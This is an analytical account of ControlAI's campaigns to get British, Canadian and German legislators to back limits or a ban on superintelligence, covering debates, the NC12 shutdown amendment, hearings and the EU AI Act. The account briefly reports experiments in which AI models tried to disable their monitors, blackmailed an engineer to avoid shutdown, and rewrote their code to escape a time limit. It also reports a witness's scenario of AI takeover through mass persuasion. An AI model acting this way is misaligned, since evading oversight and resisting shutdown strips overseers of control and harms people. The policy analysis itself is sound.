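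Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had many other points to answer and never mentioned superintelligence. He told Lake that Britain was working with allies to raise security standards and "shape responsible norms for frontier AI", meaning the most capable models. When MPs pressed him for a date for the AI bill, he said the government did not speculate on legislation.

### Two debates in the House of Lords

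Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the Lords debate on 8 January 2026 and thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech. He demanded recognition of the extinction threat, a ban in Britain and an international agreement. The discussion was much more focused than the one in the Commons, and ten of the twelve peers who spoke before the minister discussed superintelligence, human-level AI or the loss of human control (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

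At least three of the twelve had signed the campaign statement, and they wanted different things. Lord Goldsmith called for a prohibition until somebody knew how to control superintelligence, and asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Baroness Kidron worried more about Britain's dependence on American companies. She expected AI to evade control because "we have designed systems in which no one is responsible", not because it suddenly became clever. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservative front bench, wanted an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.

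Goldsmith also told the minister that many parliamentarians in the room had called for a prohibition. ControlAI's British statement does not include that demand, so he either overstated what his colleagues had signed or was referring to another letter.

The second debate that lgonza credits to ControlAI took place on 29 January. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. Ten peers spoke before the minister did, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Five supported a moratorium, including the Bishop of Hereford, who called it "the only safe way forward". Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought it highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. The other four opposed it or thought it would not work.

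Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, listed its work on AI safety at length but did not use the words "moratorium" or "superintelligence", so Hunt did not get a yes or no answer.

The government gave slightly more direct answers in shorter exchanges at question time. When Hunt asked about superintelligence on 26 January, the government replied that its definition and "whether it is achievable" were still debated (Westminster Brief). Eight days later Baroness Berger asked when it might arrive. Lord Leong, a government whip, told her that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 20 May an MP asked in the Commons whether voluntary commitments were enough, given warnings of a risk on a par with nuclear weapons. The minister pointed to existing rules and new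 powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief).

According to lgonza, by May 2026 the Backbench Business Committee, which allocates debating time among backbenchers, had also approved a Westminster Hall debate on the risks from advanced AI. lgonza gives no date for the debate, and it is unclear whether it took place.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Supporters of strict limits relied heavily on the authority of scientists and executives, as the campaign statement does. Fairfax cited the head of Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25%. Supporters also cited some experimental evidence. Lake mentioned Apollo Research's finding that an OpenAI model had tried to disable the mechanisms monitoring it, and Goldsmith described a test in which an Anthropic model that was about to be shut down tried to blackmail an engineer.

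Hardly anyone claimed the danger was imaginary. Lord Markham, a Conservative who opposed a one-sided moratorium, accepted that knowledgeable people put the risk at around 10%. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, came closest to outright doubt. She saw a great deal of hype about human-level AI and cited experts who thought language models would never reach that level without some physical form of intelligence. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, stressed how widely experts disagreed, with Geoffrey Hinton expecting superintelligence much sooner than Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher.

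Ministers treated the disagreement as a reason to keep studying. Without a shared scientific understanding, Leong said on 8 January, the government risked "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". That describes the two possible mistakes fairly, but it doesn't answer Fairfax's argument that there might be only five years to act. Leong himself said in the same speech that some experts expected AGI by 2030. If those experts are right, the evidence ministers are waiting for could arrive too late to be useful.

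Baroness Harding, a Conservative, wanted ethicists and social scientists to deal with uncertainty about AI by setting a limit long before anyone could reach it, as Britain had done for embryo research. An inquiry led by Mary Warnock between 1982 and 1984 proposed that scientists should not experiment on embryos older than 14 days. At the time, they could keep an embryo alive for only about two days. The country adopted the limit, which lasted 40 years. Leong did not address Harding's idea in his reply.

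Harding's example is a good answer to the claim that nobody can regulate a technology before it exists. But an inspector can check a 14-day limit, and nobody has an equally clear measure of how close an AI system is to superintelligence. Harding was asking for an inquiry rather than a ban. Hunt used her example three weeks later to argue for international limits, and Tarassenko used it in the same debate to argue for a commission instead of a moratorium.

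### Rules for users or rules for developers

In all three debates, ministers said that existing regulators should regulate most AI "at the point of use". The medicines regulator would deal with AI in healthcare, for example, and the financial regulator with AI in banking. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP, compared regulating the technology itself to regulating the wheel instead of the car.

This works reasonably well for biased hiring software or bad medical advice, because the harm occurs when somebody uses the product. It does not deal with loss of control, which could happen on a developer's own computers before the product has any users. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, interrupted Leong on 8 January to ask whether the policy gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that AI had several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government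 was still trying to find out which to regulate. He did not point to any existing rule that covered the developers, the companies for which the manifesto had promised binding regulation.

The government's other answer was the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it had tested more than 30 models, that companies had used the findings to strengthen their safeguards, and that it was distributing £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. This answer at least addresses the developers, but the institute depends on their cooperation. Although Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, he asked the government to consult on a law compelling companies to open their models for testing. Lloyd told him that close collaboration was the best way to proceed, but did not explain what the government would do if a company refused.

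Tarassenko's request was modest and much closer to ControlAI's statement than a moratorium would be. Many of the arguments against a halt do not apply to his request.

### Whether other countries would comply

Hunt argued that rival states had made treaties in worse times. The superpowers agreed to cut nuclear weapons in the 1980s, and almost every country has since joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. He added that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that month he would support a pause if every other company and country joined. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, thought Britain could start the talks because it had hosted the Bletchley summit and belonged to the Commonwealth.

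Clement-Jones also cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, and said that every country had signed it within two years, but ratification did not become universal until 2009. The treaty is a success, but the comparison is weaker than he made it sound, because manufacturers could develop substitutes for the banned chemicals, and a country that gave up superintelligence would have no equivalent substitute.

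In December Ben Spencer, the Conservative technology spokesman, called it "naive at best and dangerous at worst" to expect hostile states to observe such agreements. Markham developed the point in January, saying that North Korea had managed to build nuclear weapons even though doing so takes huge, visible facilities. Superintelligence, he argued, would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, and whoever built it first would probably win everything. He worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda winning than about Western companies.

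Markham was arguing against a unilateral moratorium, though, while Hunt had asked for an international one. Markham's argument bears more on Fairfax's demand for a ban in Britain alone. His claim about resources is also doubtful for today's most advanced systems. As Goldsmith had pointed out three weeks earlier, these need very large data centres and state-of-the-art chips, which manufacturers can make only with a small number of specialised machines. A terrorist group could hardly assemble the necessary chips and data centres unnoticed. Markham's claim would be stronger if better methods allowed developers to build superintelligence with far less computing power.

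Markham and Hunt disagreed more fundamentally about whether the winner of the race would control the system. Markham assumed it would, while Hunt thought even the winner might lose control of its infrastructure and weapons, in which case no government would have an interest in getting there first. Markham had conceded that AI might pursue goals different from ours, but he did not explain why the winner would be safe from that danger.

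Hunt could not easily answer Neville-Jones's objection that an agreement without the United States would leave out the country where the leading companies are based. Neville-Jones expected Trump's administration to obstruct an agreement, and she concluded that Britain should act at home by requiring researchers to tell the government what they were working on and companies to report how they used AI. Lloyd listed British contributions to a Council of Europe convention, two United Nations initiatives and a ten-country network for testing AI. These show that Britain has some influence, but she did not claim that any of them would limit how powerful AI may become.

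### Growth

Ministers repeatedly brought up the economy. Lloyd cited £500 million for British AI companies and five "growth zones" for data centres. He argued that leading in AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all", because a country that depends on other people's technology has little say over it. This is a plausible argument about bargaining power, but it leaves open whether anyone could control a superintelligent system.

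Lord Patel, a crossbencher, feared that restrictions would slow medical research and gave the example of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Tarassenko had used AlphaFold as his example of a narrow AI built for one purpose. The campaign statement welcomes such systems, so AlphaFold is poor evidence that medicine needs general superintelligence.

Some of the pressure for a law came from people who wanted economic growth. Spencer and Lord Colgrain, both Conservatives, did not want a ban, but they complained that companies could not plan while the government kept promising regulation without describing it. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, cited research in which 72% of the public said they would be more comfortable with AI if it were properly regulated.

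### What amendment NC12 would have allowed

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel followed his speeches with a proposed amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to large data centres. He drafted the amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), with ControlAI's help. Sobel and Computer Weekly both described it as a "kill switch" for data centres.

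Eleven MPs co-sponsored it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, Lake from Plaid Cymru, and Mohamed. Four of them had taken part in the December debate. Lake, Mohamed and Neil Duncan-Jordan spoke, and Dawn Butler chaired it.

The text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The clause would not have created the switch immediately. It would have allowed the government to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

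- Something has compromised the security or operation of a computer network that the bill covers.
- An AI system has caused or contributed to this, whether it acted by itself or on somebody's instructions. The system must already be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services.
- The result is a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

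Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the government and hold regular exercises, and failing to do so would be a crime. The Secretary of State would have to explain a shutdown order to Parliament within seven days of issuing it.

The Secretary of State would also report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies. Each report would have to cover, among other subjects, the development of AI with the dangerous abilities that the Canadian campaign statement attributes to superintelligence. This wording appears in a list of report topics, with "superintelligent AI" as an example of a wider category, and no power to shut anything down depends on it. ControlAI is therefore reading it generously when it presents it as a definition of superintelligence, potentially the first in any law.

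### A blackout put through the tests

Suppose thousands of British businesses use an AI agent running in a data centre near London. One night the agent starts changing settings in the software that controls the electricity grid, and engineers cannot stop it.

This case meets all three tests because the grid's software is compromised, an AI system available to many people in Britain is responsible, and a large blackout is likely. The Secretary of State would not need to know whether a hacker was directing the agent. They could order the operator to switch off either the agent alone or the whole data centre. The clause does not require the narrower order, even if hospitals use the same data centre. The data centre could reopen only after an investigation and steps to prevent a repeat.

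If the company is still developing the agent and only its own researchers can use it, the blackout is just as likely, but the second test is not met because the system is not available to the public or to essential services. This is a serious gap in a measure concerned with superintelligence, which might first become dangerous inside the company building it. In a debate on national emergencies on 2 June, Sobel said that the switch would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)), but the wording does not reliably achieve that.

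He also said that ministers could act on sufficient evidence that things would go wrong. The catastrophe may still be in the future, but the first test requires that a network has already been compromised. A minister who learned that a company was about to train a dangerous system would have to wait. If the agent had by then copied itself to servers abroad, a British shutdown order would come too late.

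Sobel told the same debate that "there is no big red button" for a dangerous data centre. However, the bill already lets the Secretary of State give directions to regulated bodies in the interests of national security, and ministers could argue that this would cover some emergencies. NC12 would still have added a power specifically for shutdowns and a duty on operators to prepare for one.

### 16 June: a debate but no vote

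On 3 June Parliament's website still listed NC12 as not considered by the House. The House considered it on 16 June at the bill's report stage, when the whole Commons can propose changes. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the clause among the amendments up for debate, and Sobel spoke. Luke Myer, another Labour MP, supported "the need for last-resort powers in relation to data centres", according to Hansard (2026), the official record. Spencer discussed several amendments for the Conservatives but did not mention NC12.

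MPs never voted on Sobel's clause. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records votes on three other amendments, all of which the government defeated, and the bill left the Commons without the clause. Its Labour sponsors therefore never had to choose between the clause and their whips. Hansard shows that when MPs voted on a Conservative proposal for a register of hostile foreign powers, Sobel and five of his Labour co-sponsors sided with the government, while Lake and the two Conservatives voted against it. That vote was on a different subject, but it suggests that sponsoring an amendment together does little to make MPs from different parties vote together.

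The bill went to the House of Lords on 17 June, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). Kidron and Clement-Jones proposed an amendment there adding AI products to the bill's list of digital services, to find out whether the government thought the definition already included them (UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). Their amendment concerns ordinary cybersecurity duties and contains no shutdown power. The bill had still not passed on 30 November 2026, which in principle left peers time to revive Sobel's clause. By then Sobel had introduced a separate bill to prohibit superintelligence.

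## 2025 and 2026 in Canada: MPs and senators ask for an international ban

On 3 June 2026, ControlAI opened a public campaign in Canada. Its 33 supporters, all MPs or senators, wanted their government to negotiate an international prohibition on superintelligence, a stronger demand than the British campaign had made. The list had only 13 names because one MP had signed for his whole party.

### One researcher and more than 120 briefings

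Samuel Buteau leads ControlAI's work in Canada. He previously did AI research for more than ten years, most recently at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where he worked on safety with Yoshua Bengio. ControlAI reports briefing more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, including 34 whom Buteau briefed alone in February 2026. In March, Andrea Miotti wrote that the organisation still had only one staff member in Canada. In Britain, García Martínez had taken about a year and a half to brief a similar number of parliamentarians.

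It probably helped Buteau that ControlAI had already tested its methods on British legislators, and that Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists best known for warning about AI, work at Canadian universities.

abramdemski, a writer on the forum LessWrong who talks with Buteau regularly, says that he always concentrates on the risk of extinction. Buteau told him about working to convince one politician not to confuse that risk with other problems of AI. abramdemski supports the campaign and trusts Buteau, so he is a friendly witness, but the Canadian text is consistent with his account. It doesn't mention cyberattacks, deepfakes or dependence on American companies, the worries that brought some British peers to the cause.

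### A treaty instead of a domestic law

Canadian signatories call protection from superintelligence, "at home and abroad", a national security priority, and they want Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit its development. No parliament can create such a regime by itself, whereas British signatories ask ministers to keep a promise of binding regulation, which Parliament could do alone by passing a law.

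In Canada, ControlAI had less basis for asking the government to honour a promise of strict AI rules. The previous government's attempt at a general AI law, Bill C-27, had lapsed without passing. Evan Solomon, who became the country's first AI minister in 2025, said in one of his first speeches that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation".

The Canadian statement is harder to sign than the British one because it uses the word "prohibit". But a treaty would also bind American and Chinese companies, which makes signing easier because signatories don't have to defend restricting only Canadian firms. The statement also leaves the difficult details to the negotiators, including who would conduct inspections and what Canada should do if the United States refused to join.

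### How 13 names make 33 supporters

Twelve of the 13 politicians on ControlAI's list in early June signed for themselves. The other, Martin Champoux, signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", a party that favours Quebec's independence and runs candidates only there. According to abramdemski, the total at the launch was 33, which leaves 21 Bloc MPs, including Champoux.

The Bloc won 22 seats in the April 2025 general election. One went to Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, whom ControlAI lists separately as an independent. If nobody else has joined or left, the party has 21 MPs without him, and 21 plus 12 is 33. ControlAI therefore almost certainly counted every Bloc MP.

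| Party or group | Signed for themselves | Counted through the party |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc Québécois MPs | 0 | 21 |
| Conservative MPs | 4 | 0 |
| Liberal MPs | 3 | 0 |
| Independent MPs | 1 | 0 |
| Independent Senators Group | 2 | 0 |
| Canadian Senators Group | 1 | 0 |
| Conservative senators | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **21** |

The signatories from the governing Liberal Party are the MPs Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, all of whom have served in the cabinet. The Conservative MPs who signed are William Stevenson, Joël Godin, Cathay Wagantall and Arnold Viersen. The senators are Colin Deacon, Tony Loffreda, Kim Pate and Mary Jane McCallum. Canadian senators, like British peers, are unelected, and most belong to groups not tied to a party.

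No New Democrat or Green is on the list. The New Democrats, on the left of Canadian politics, won seven seats in 2025 and the Greens won one, so their absence hardly changes the total. It is still a little surprising, because all four Green MPs elected in Britain in 2024 signed.

Three more senators, Paulette Senior, Judy White and Jim Quinn, had joined by mid-June. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* lists them but gives the total only as "more than 30". Counting the Bloc as before, the latest list has 36 people, 29 MPs and seven senators. That is 8% of the Canadian Parliament's 448 seats, slightly more than ControlAI's share at Westminster. Without the Bloc, the list has 15 people, or 3.5% of the remaining seats.

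Only three of the 169 Liberals elected in 2025 signed, and four of the 144 Conservatives. If ControlAI had briefed 120 legislators by the launch, at most one in ten of them had signed individually, compared with almost half of the uncommitted legislators it met in Britain. This suggests that many of the politicians who listened to Buteau were not ready to call for a ban in public, although the comparison is somewhat unfair to him. He was asking for more, his campaign had only just begun, and any Bloc MP he had persuaded no longer needed to sign.

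### What it means when a party signs

An individual signature shows that one legislator considered the statement and was willing to defend it, whereas Champoux's shows that his party took a position. Some of the other 20 MPs may have argued for it, while others may never have read it or met Buteau. Counting all 21 separately would exaggerate how many legislators the briefings persuaded. A reader who sees "33 politicians across party lines" would not guess that almost two-thirds of them came from one party through one signature.

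A party can get more done in Parliament, though, than the same number of scattered backbenchers. Its MPs can ask questions in turn and vote together. The Bloc also has its own members on committees, and on a few days each year it can choose the motion that the House of Commons debates. Individual Liberals and Conservatives would have to persuade their own leaders first.

The Bloc's position also carries over to new MPs when old ones retire, but if the party reversed it, the campaign would immediately lose most of its Canadian supporters. The Bloc cannot form a national government because it contests seats only in Quebec. It can press ministers to negotiate a treaty, but it will not lead the negotiations.

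### The ethics committee asks about Russia and China

In the six months before the launch, parliamentary committees heard from people connected with ControlAI. The organisation lists appearances before four committees: the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications, and the House of Commons committees on ethics and on industry. Miotti credits ControlAI's work for a series of hearings. Other witnesses at those hearings included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and David Krueger, who later endorsed the Canadian statement.

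The ethics committee, which also covers privacy and access to information, was studying how to regulate AI. On 1 December 2025 it heard Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran Conjecture, an AI safety company. They appeared for Conjecture, but both told the MPs about their ties to ControlAI, which Leahy advised and Alfour had helped to found. Leahy asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as a threat that could cause human extinction, start negotiating an international ban, and prevent anyone from building it on Canadian soil. The June campaign statement does not explicitly call for a domestic ban.

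Members of both large parties worried that other countries might not agree to stop, according to *Evidence* (2025) from the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, feared that Canada would fall behind if it stopped and others did not. Michael Barrett, also a Conservative, asked what would happen if Russia or China stayed outside a treaty, and whether Canada could use its own AI models as a defence. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, agreed with the witnesses about the danger but was "not very optimistic" about an agreement.

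Alfour replied to Barrett that if anyone built superintelligence, every country would lose, including the one that built it. Until then, he said, countries really are in a race, because they can still control their systems and gain a lot from stronger ones. On this account, a government has good reason to get as close to superintelligence as it dares, even if it believes everything ControlAI says about the dangers of building it. Alfour concluded that an agreement was essential, but he did not say whether a Canadian model could defend the country in the meantime.

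Sari also asked whether "halt" meant halting the development of AI or its use. Leahy said development, and only of superintelligence, since he and Alfour enjoyed using many existing products. He warned against waiting for a dangerous system to appear, because it would be a computer file that people could copy and might never be able to delete, and its makers might not recognise what they had until it was too late.

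The witnesses therefore wanted to control precursors, as ControlAI's draft British bill does. When Luc Thériault of the Bloc asked how, Alfour suggested banning research programmes that aim at superintelligence, limiting the free release of powerful models and fitting data centres with emergency switches. He admitted that the list would keep changing, since superintelligence gets easier to build as methods improve. Some precursors, such as data centres, are also valuable for ordinary business, and he thought no country should alone bear the cost of restricting them. The Canadian campaign statement doesn't mention precursors, so its signatories have endorsed the treaty's aim without taking a view on controlling precursors, the most expensive part of the treaty.

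Miotti addressed the same committee on 26 January 2026. He argued that a few countries could begin and others would follow, as happened after Japan and Britain moved to ban human cloning. Sari answered that cloning and nuclear weapons are tied to a territory in a way that software is not. Miotti's best response was Lord Goldsmith's point in the Lords about huge data centres and scarce chips. But the ban on human cloning was much easier to agree on, because cloning never promised the profit or military advantage that AI companies and governments expect from more powerful systems.

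### The Senate hearing of 15 April 2026

By April, Leahy was ControlAI's director for the United States. He spoke by video to the Senate committee on transport and communications, which was studying AI in those sectors. This time his third request was that the government monitor the development of superintelligence and plan for different scenarios. He no longer asked for a ban within Canada.

He told the senators that experts widely expected the first superintelligence within two to five years, and that hardly any now thought it was more than ten years away. He overstated the agreement among experts, who still debate whether superintelligence is possible.

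The Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026) records senators reacting in very different ways. Donna Dasko asked what a machine would want, since it doesn't desire wealth or prestige as humans do. Leahy replied that nobody knows. He expected the threat to come from millions of AI systems with different tasks competing for resources and power. He expected some forces with simple or incomprehensible goals to emerge from that competition. When Dasko asked how AI could take political control in a democracy, he described mass persuasion, in which every citizen would have a "personalized KGB agent" to befriend, bribe or blackmail them. A state can't train enough human agents to do this, but a company can copy a capable AI system a million times.

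Todd Lewis asked whether some AI systems could police others. Leahy replied that the claim appeared in many press releases, but that no adequate effort existed for systems smarter than people. He preferred the nuclear industry's approach, in which a company must convince a regulator that its reactor design is safe before building it. He said no AI developer would currently know how to make that case for superintelligence. Krueger makes a similar point in his endorsement of the Canadian campaign.

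Duncan Wilson thought the technology could no longer be contained. He said stopping the work in friendly countries would be "like squeezing Jell-O", because the work would move somewhere less careful. Leahy proposed starting with American allies such as Canada and then bringing in hostile states. He wanted to "reserve the right to self-defence" against those who broke the rules, as countries do with weapons of mass destruction. That could mean using force, which signatories of the Canadian statement have not agreed to.

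Paula Simons dismissed the subject. She said that "since I don't believe in the Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, she would put her questions to the other witness, Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary. Simons asked her about children's use of chatbots.

Laidlaw had offered Leahy some support a few minutes earlier. She wanted most AI law to manage risk, but pointed out that this means accepting that some things will go wrong. For dangers like the ones he described, she thought the law should include "no-go zones". This may be the most useful thing Leahy's side heard that evening, because Laidlaw was not part of the campaign, though she did not call for a treaty.

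None of the Liberals, Conservatives or senators who questioned the witnesses at these hearings was on the list of signatories by mid-June. Thériault is covered by his party's endorsement.

### A committee report without a ban

ControlAI's account of its work with the four committees includes testimony and written evidence, but no recommendation from any of them to prohibit superintelligence.

A different Senate committee, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology, came closest to the subject in an interim report of June 2026. Its 29 witnesses included Hinton and Bengio but not ControlAI. The committee reported that many experts had warned of an existential threat to humanity from AI approaching superintelligence. It listed global governance and emergency planning for "the existential threat posed by the potential development of superintelligence" among the priorities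 for its future work.

None of the committee's seven recommendations is a ban. The closest is an urgent call for a comprehensive legal framework for AI, with compulsory testing before release and an independent regulator. The committee wanted the framework to follow the precautionary principle, which holds that the government should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting when the harm could be serious or irreversible. The committee did not use the principle to call for a prohibition on superintelligence, though it could support one. The committee's demands resemble the British campaign statement more than the Canadian one. Senior, a member of the committee, signed the Canadian statement around the same time.

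### The strategy and the chatbot bill

The government published its national AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June, the day after ControlAI's launch. The timing was good for publicity, but the signatures came too late to influence the strategy. The Senate committee's summary of it emphasises jobs, Canadian values and the industries where AI could help most, along with a commitment to work with other countries on safe AI. The strategy also gave C$50 million to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tests and studies advanced systems.

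Six days later the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would restrict access to social media for people under 16, require chatbot services to protect users from harmful content and create a commission to enforce the rules. The Senate committee welcomed the bill but noted that it was not meant to regulate AI in general. A company could train a superintelligent system in Canada without breaking any rule in the bill, as long as it didn't offer the public a chatbot.

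The bill covers products people already use. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, called it a good first step whose effect would depend on the details, according to rdnewsNOW's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted the government to go further against chatbots that flatter their users.

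### What Solomon and Carney said in September

Thériault complained in December that Solomon did not want to meet the ethics committee, but the minister appeared before it on 5 February 2026 (*Evidence*, 2026). In September, events forced him to speak about extinction more often.

A researcher who had quit Anthropic said that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all". On 9 September Solomon replied that solutions existed and that the government was following the situation at the company, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026). When asked at a conference in Montreal a week later whether AI posed an existential risk, he said, "We take all the risks seriously," and pointed to the safety institute's funding. He also announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, Bengio's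 non-profit, which is trying to design AI that is safe from the start.

Funding safer designs is compatible with banning dangerous ones, and Canada may well get more from LawZero than from another declaration. But the funding does not limit what other developers build.

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, was on the same panel. He objected to people presenting a gut feeling about the chance of extinction, such as 10%, as a measurement. The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that he also accused the large American companies of seeking rules that would keep out competitors. His first complaint is fair, though the Canadian campaign statement contains no such number. The second is a reason to be careful about who writes the rules, but American companies trying to protect their lead would be unlikely to want a treaty that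 stopped them too.

Prime Minister Mark Carney went further than his minister that week, proposing an international "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators but cannot legally compel them to do anything. A similar board for AI could agree on standards and warn of danger, but it would need much stronger powers to enforce a ban.

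On 22 September, Carney signed a joint statement at the United Nations by 20 countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) quotes the statement. The countries agreed that the most advanced models pose serious risks if nobody manages them properly, and noted that AI systems had recently got around safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They wanted UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when AI passed certain levels of ability.

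This was the closest the Canadian government had come to the campaign's demand. It accepted that countries might need to check on one another, which is the "verify" half of the slogan. But inspectors need a rule to enforce, and the published extracts contain no promise to prohibit anything. Donald Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, so even this modest plan lacked American support.

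The next day reporters asked Solomon whether Canada was leading these efforts. He answered that it was "advocating alongside our partners" and talked about his chatbot legislation, then said Canada had a "very leading" role because of its C$150 million for Bengio's work (The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026)). The 33 supporters had asked Canada to negotiate a ban, but the minister would not say that it was leading even the talks on oversight. In November he voiced concern about the "frontier of AI" and said the government would keep Canadians safe (Jäger's *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (2026)).

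### No sign of a Canadian bill or motion

There is no sign that anyone has introduced a bill or motion on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI doesn't claim one among its results in Canada. The Senate committee discussed Bill C-34 at length in June without mentioning a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and the Canadian Press named none in September when it examined whether Canada would regulate AI. A bill or motion may still exist, since a backbencher's motion can attract very little notice.

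The Senate of Canada's *Need for Safe and Productive Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a more general debate about AI, in an inquiry that Senator Rosemary Moodie started. Senators can make speeches in an inquiry, but it ends without a vote.

A motion would suit the Canadian statement better than a bill, because the government negotiates treaties and Parliament can only urge it to begin. The Bloc could propose a motion on a day when it controls the agenda. Even if the motion passed, it would probably not bind ministers, but it would make every Liberal and Conservative MP take a position. The campaign had so far persuaded only seven of them to do so.

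## 2023 to 2026 in Germany, the European Parliament and other legislatures

ControlAI wants to repeat its British method abroad. Andrea Miotti's report on 2025 describes an expansion into Germany, Canada and the United States, and plans for a presence in the remaining G7 countries, France, Italy and Japan. It had achieved little in Germany by spring 2026. Unlike Britain and Canada, Germany is already covered by binding European Union law on the most powerful AI models, and the German parliament cannot easily add to that law.

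### One German name on an unfinished page

In April 2026 ControlAI's page for Germany listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat in the 630-member Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. Like the Labour backbenchers who signed in Britain, he belonged to a governing party. The Social Democrats govern in coalition with the Christian Democrats.

The page was plainly a draft. It called protecting "Germans" from superintelligence a national security priority, but then asked Canada to negotiate the treaty. It also invited members of the House of Lords to sign and offered them ControlAI's British bill. The rest of the text was the Canadian statement, which ControlAI did not launch publicly until June.

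Mieves presumably agreed that Germany should negotiate a prohibition, though it is unclear from the page which wording he saw. ControlAI may have added other names since. Because the page was unfinished and listed only Mieves, it is better evidence that the campaign had barely started than that German politicians had rejected it.

### The AfD asks about a moratorium

In the summer of 2025 the AfD, a far-right party and the largest in opposition, had already asked the German government about halting some AI development. It did so in a *Kleine Anfrage*, a list of written questions that the government has to answer. The party cited two experiments. One was Anthropic's blackmail test, which Lord Goldsmith later described in the House of Lords. The AfD said the model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail in 84% of the scenarios. In the other, a system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI changed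 its own code to get around a time limit.

The AfD asked whether ministers were considering a moratorium on AI that could modify itself until comprehensive legal and ethical rules were in place. It also asked about a special licence for systems with humanlike autonomy. Asking these questions did not commit the party to supporting a moratorium. Self-modifying AI is also different from superintelligence, since a fairly simple program can rewrite its own code.

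The Bundesregierung (federal government) replied on 21 July in *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025). It addressed the moratorium together with three other questions and never gave a yes or no. It explained that the EU's AI Act regulates AI models and that Germany planned no national rules on models alongside it. It did not answer the question about the licence, but referred the AfD to a future law that would name the German supervisory authorities. It had no further information about the Claude test.

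The German government also acknowledged that no binding international regulation of AI existed. The closest example it cited was a Council of Europe convention, signed in September 2024 by the EU, the United States, Britain and others. The G7 countries had relied on a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The government wanted international rules that promote innovation and keep AI safe, but did not say which it would choose if the two conflicted.

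The other parties in the Bundestag refuse to work with the AfD, so its interest in the subject does little to help build a cross-party list like the British one. The AfD's interest could also make some politicians more reluctant to join.

### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2025 it has placed transparency and copyright duties on all companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. The Act adds further duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

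That threshold applies to the total number of calculations in training, though the German government's reply mistakenly describes the unit as calculations per second. Ten thousand AI chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach it in about 29 days.

Under Article 55 of the Act, the provider of such a model has to do four things:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
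- assess and reduce the systemic risks it could pose in the EU
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

The EU AI Act's preamble lists loss of control and models that copy themselves among the risks. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises model providers directly. From August 2026 the Commission could fine them up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

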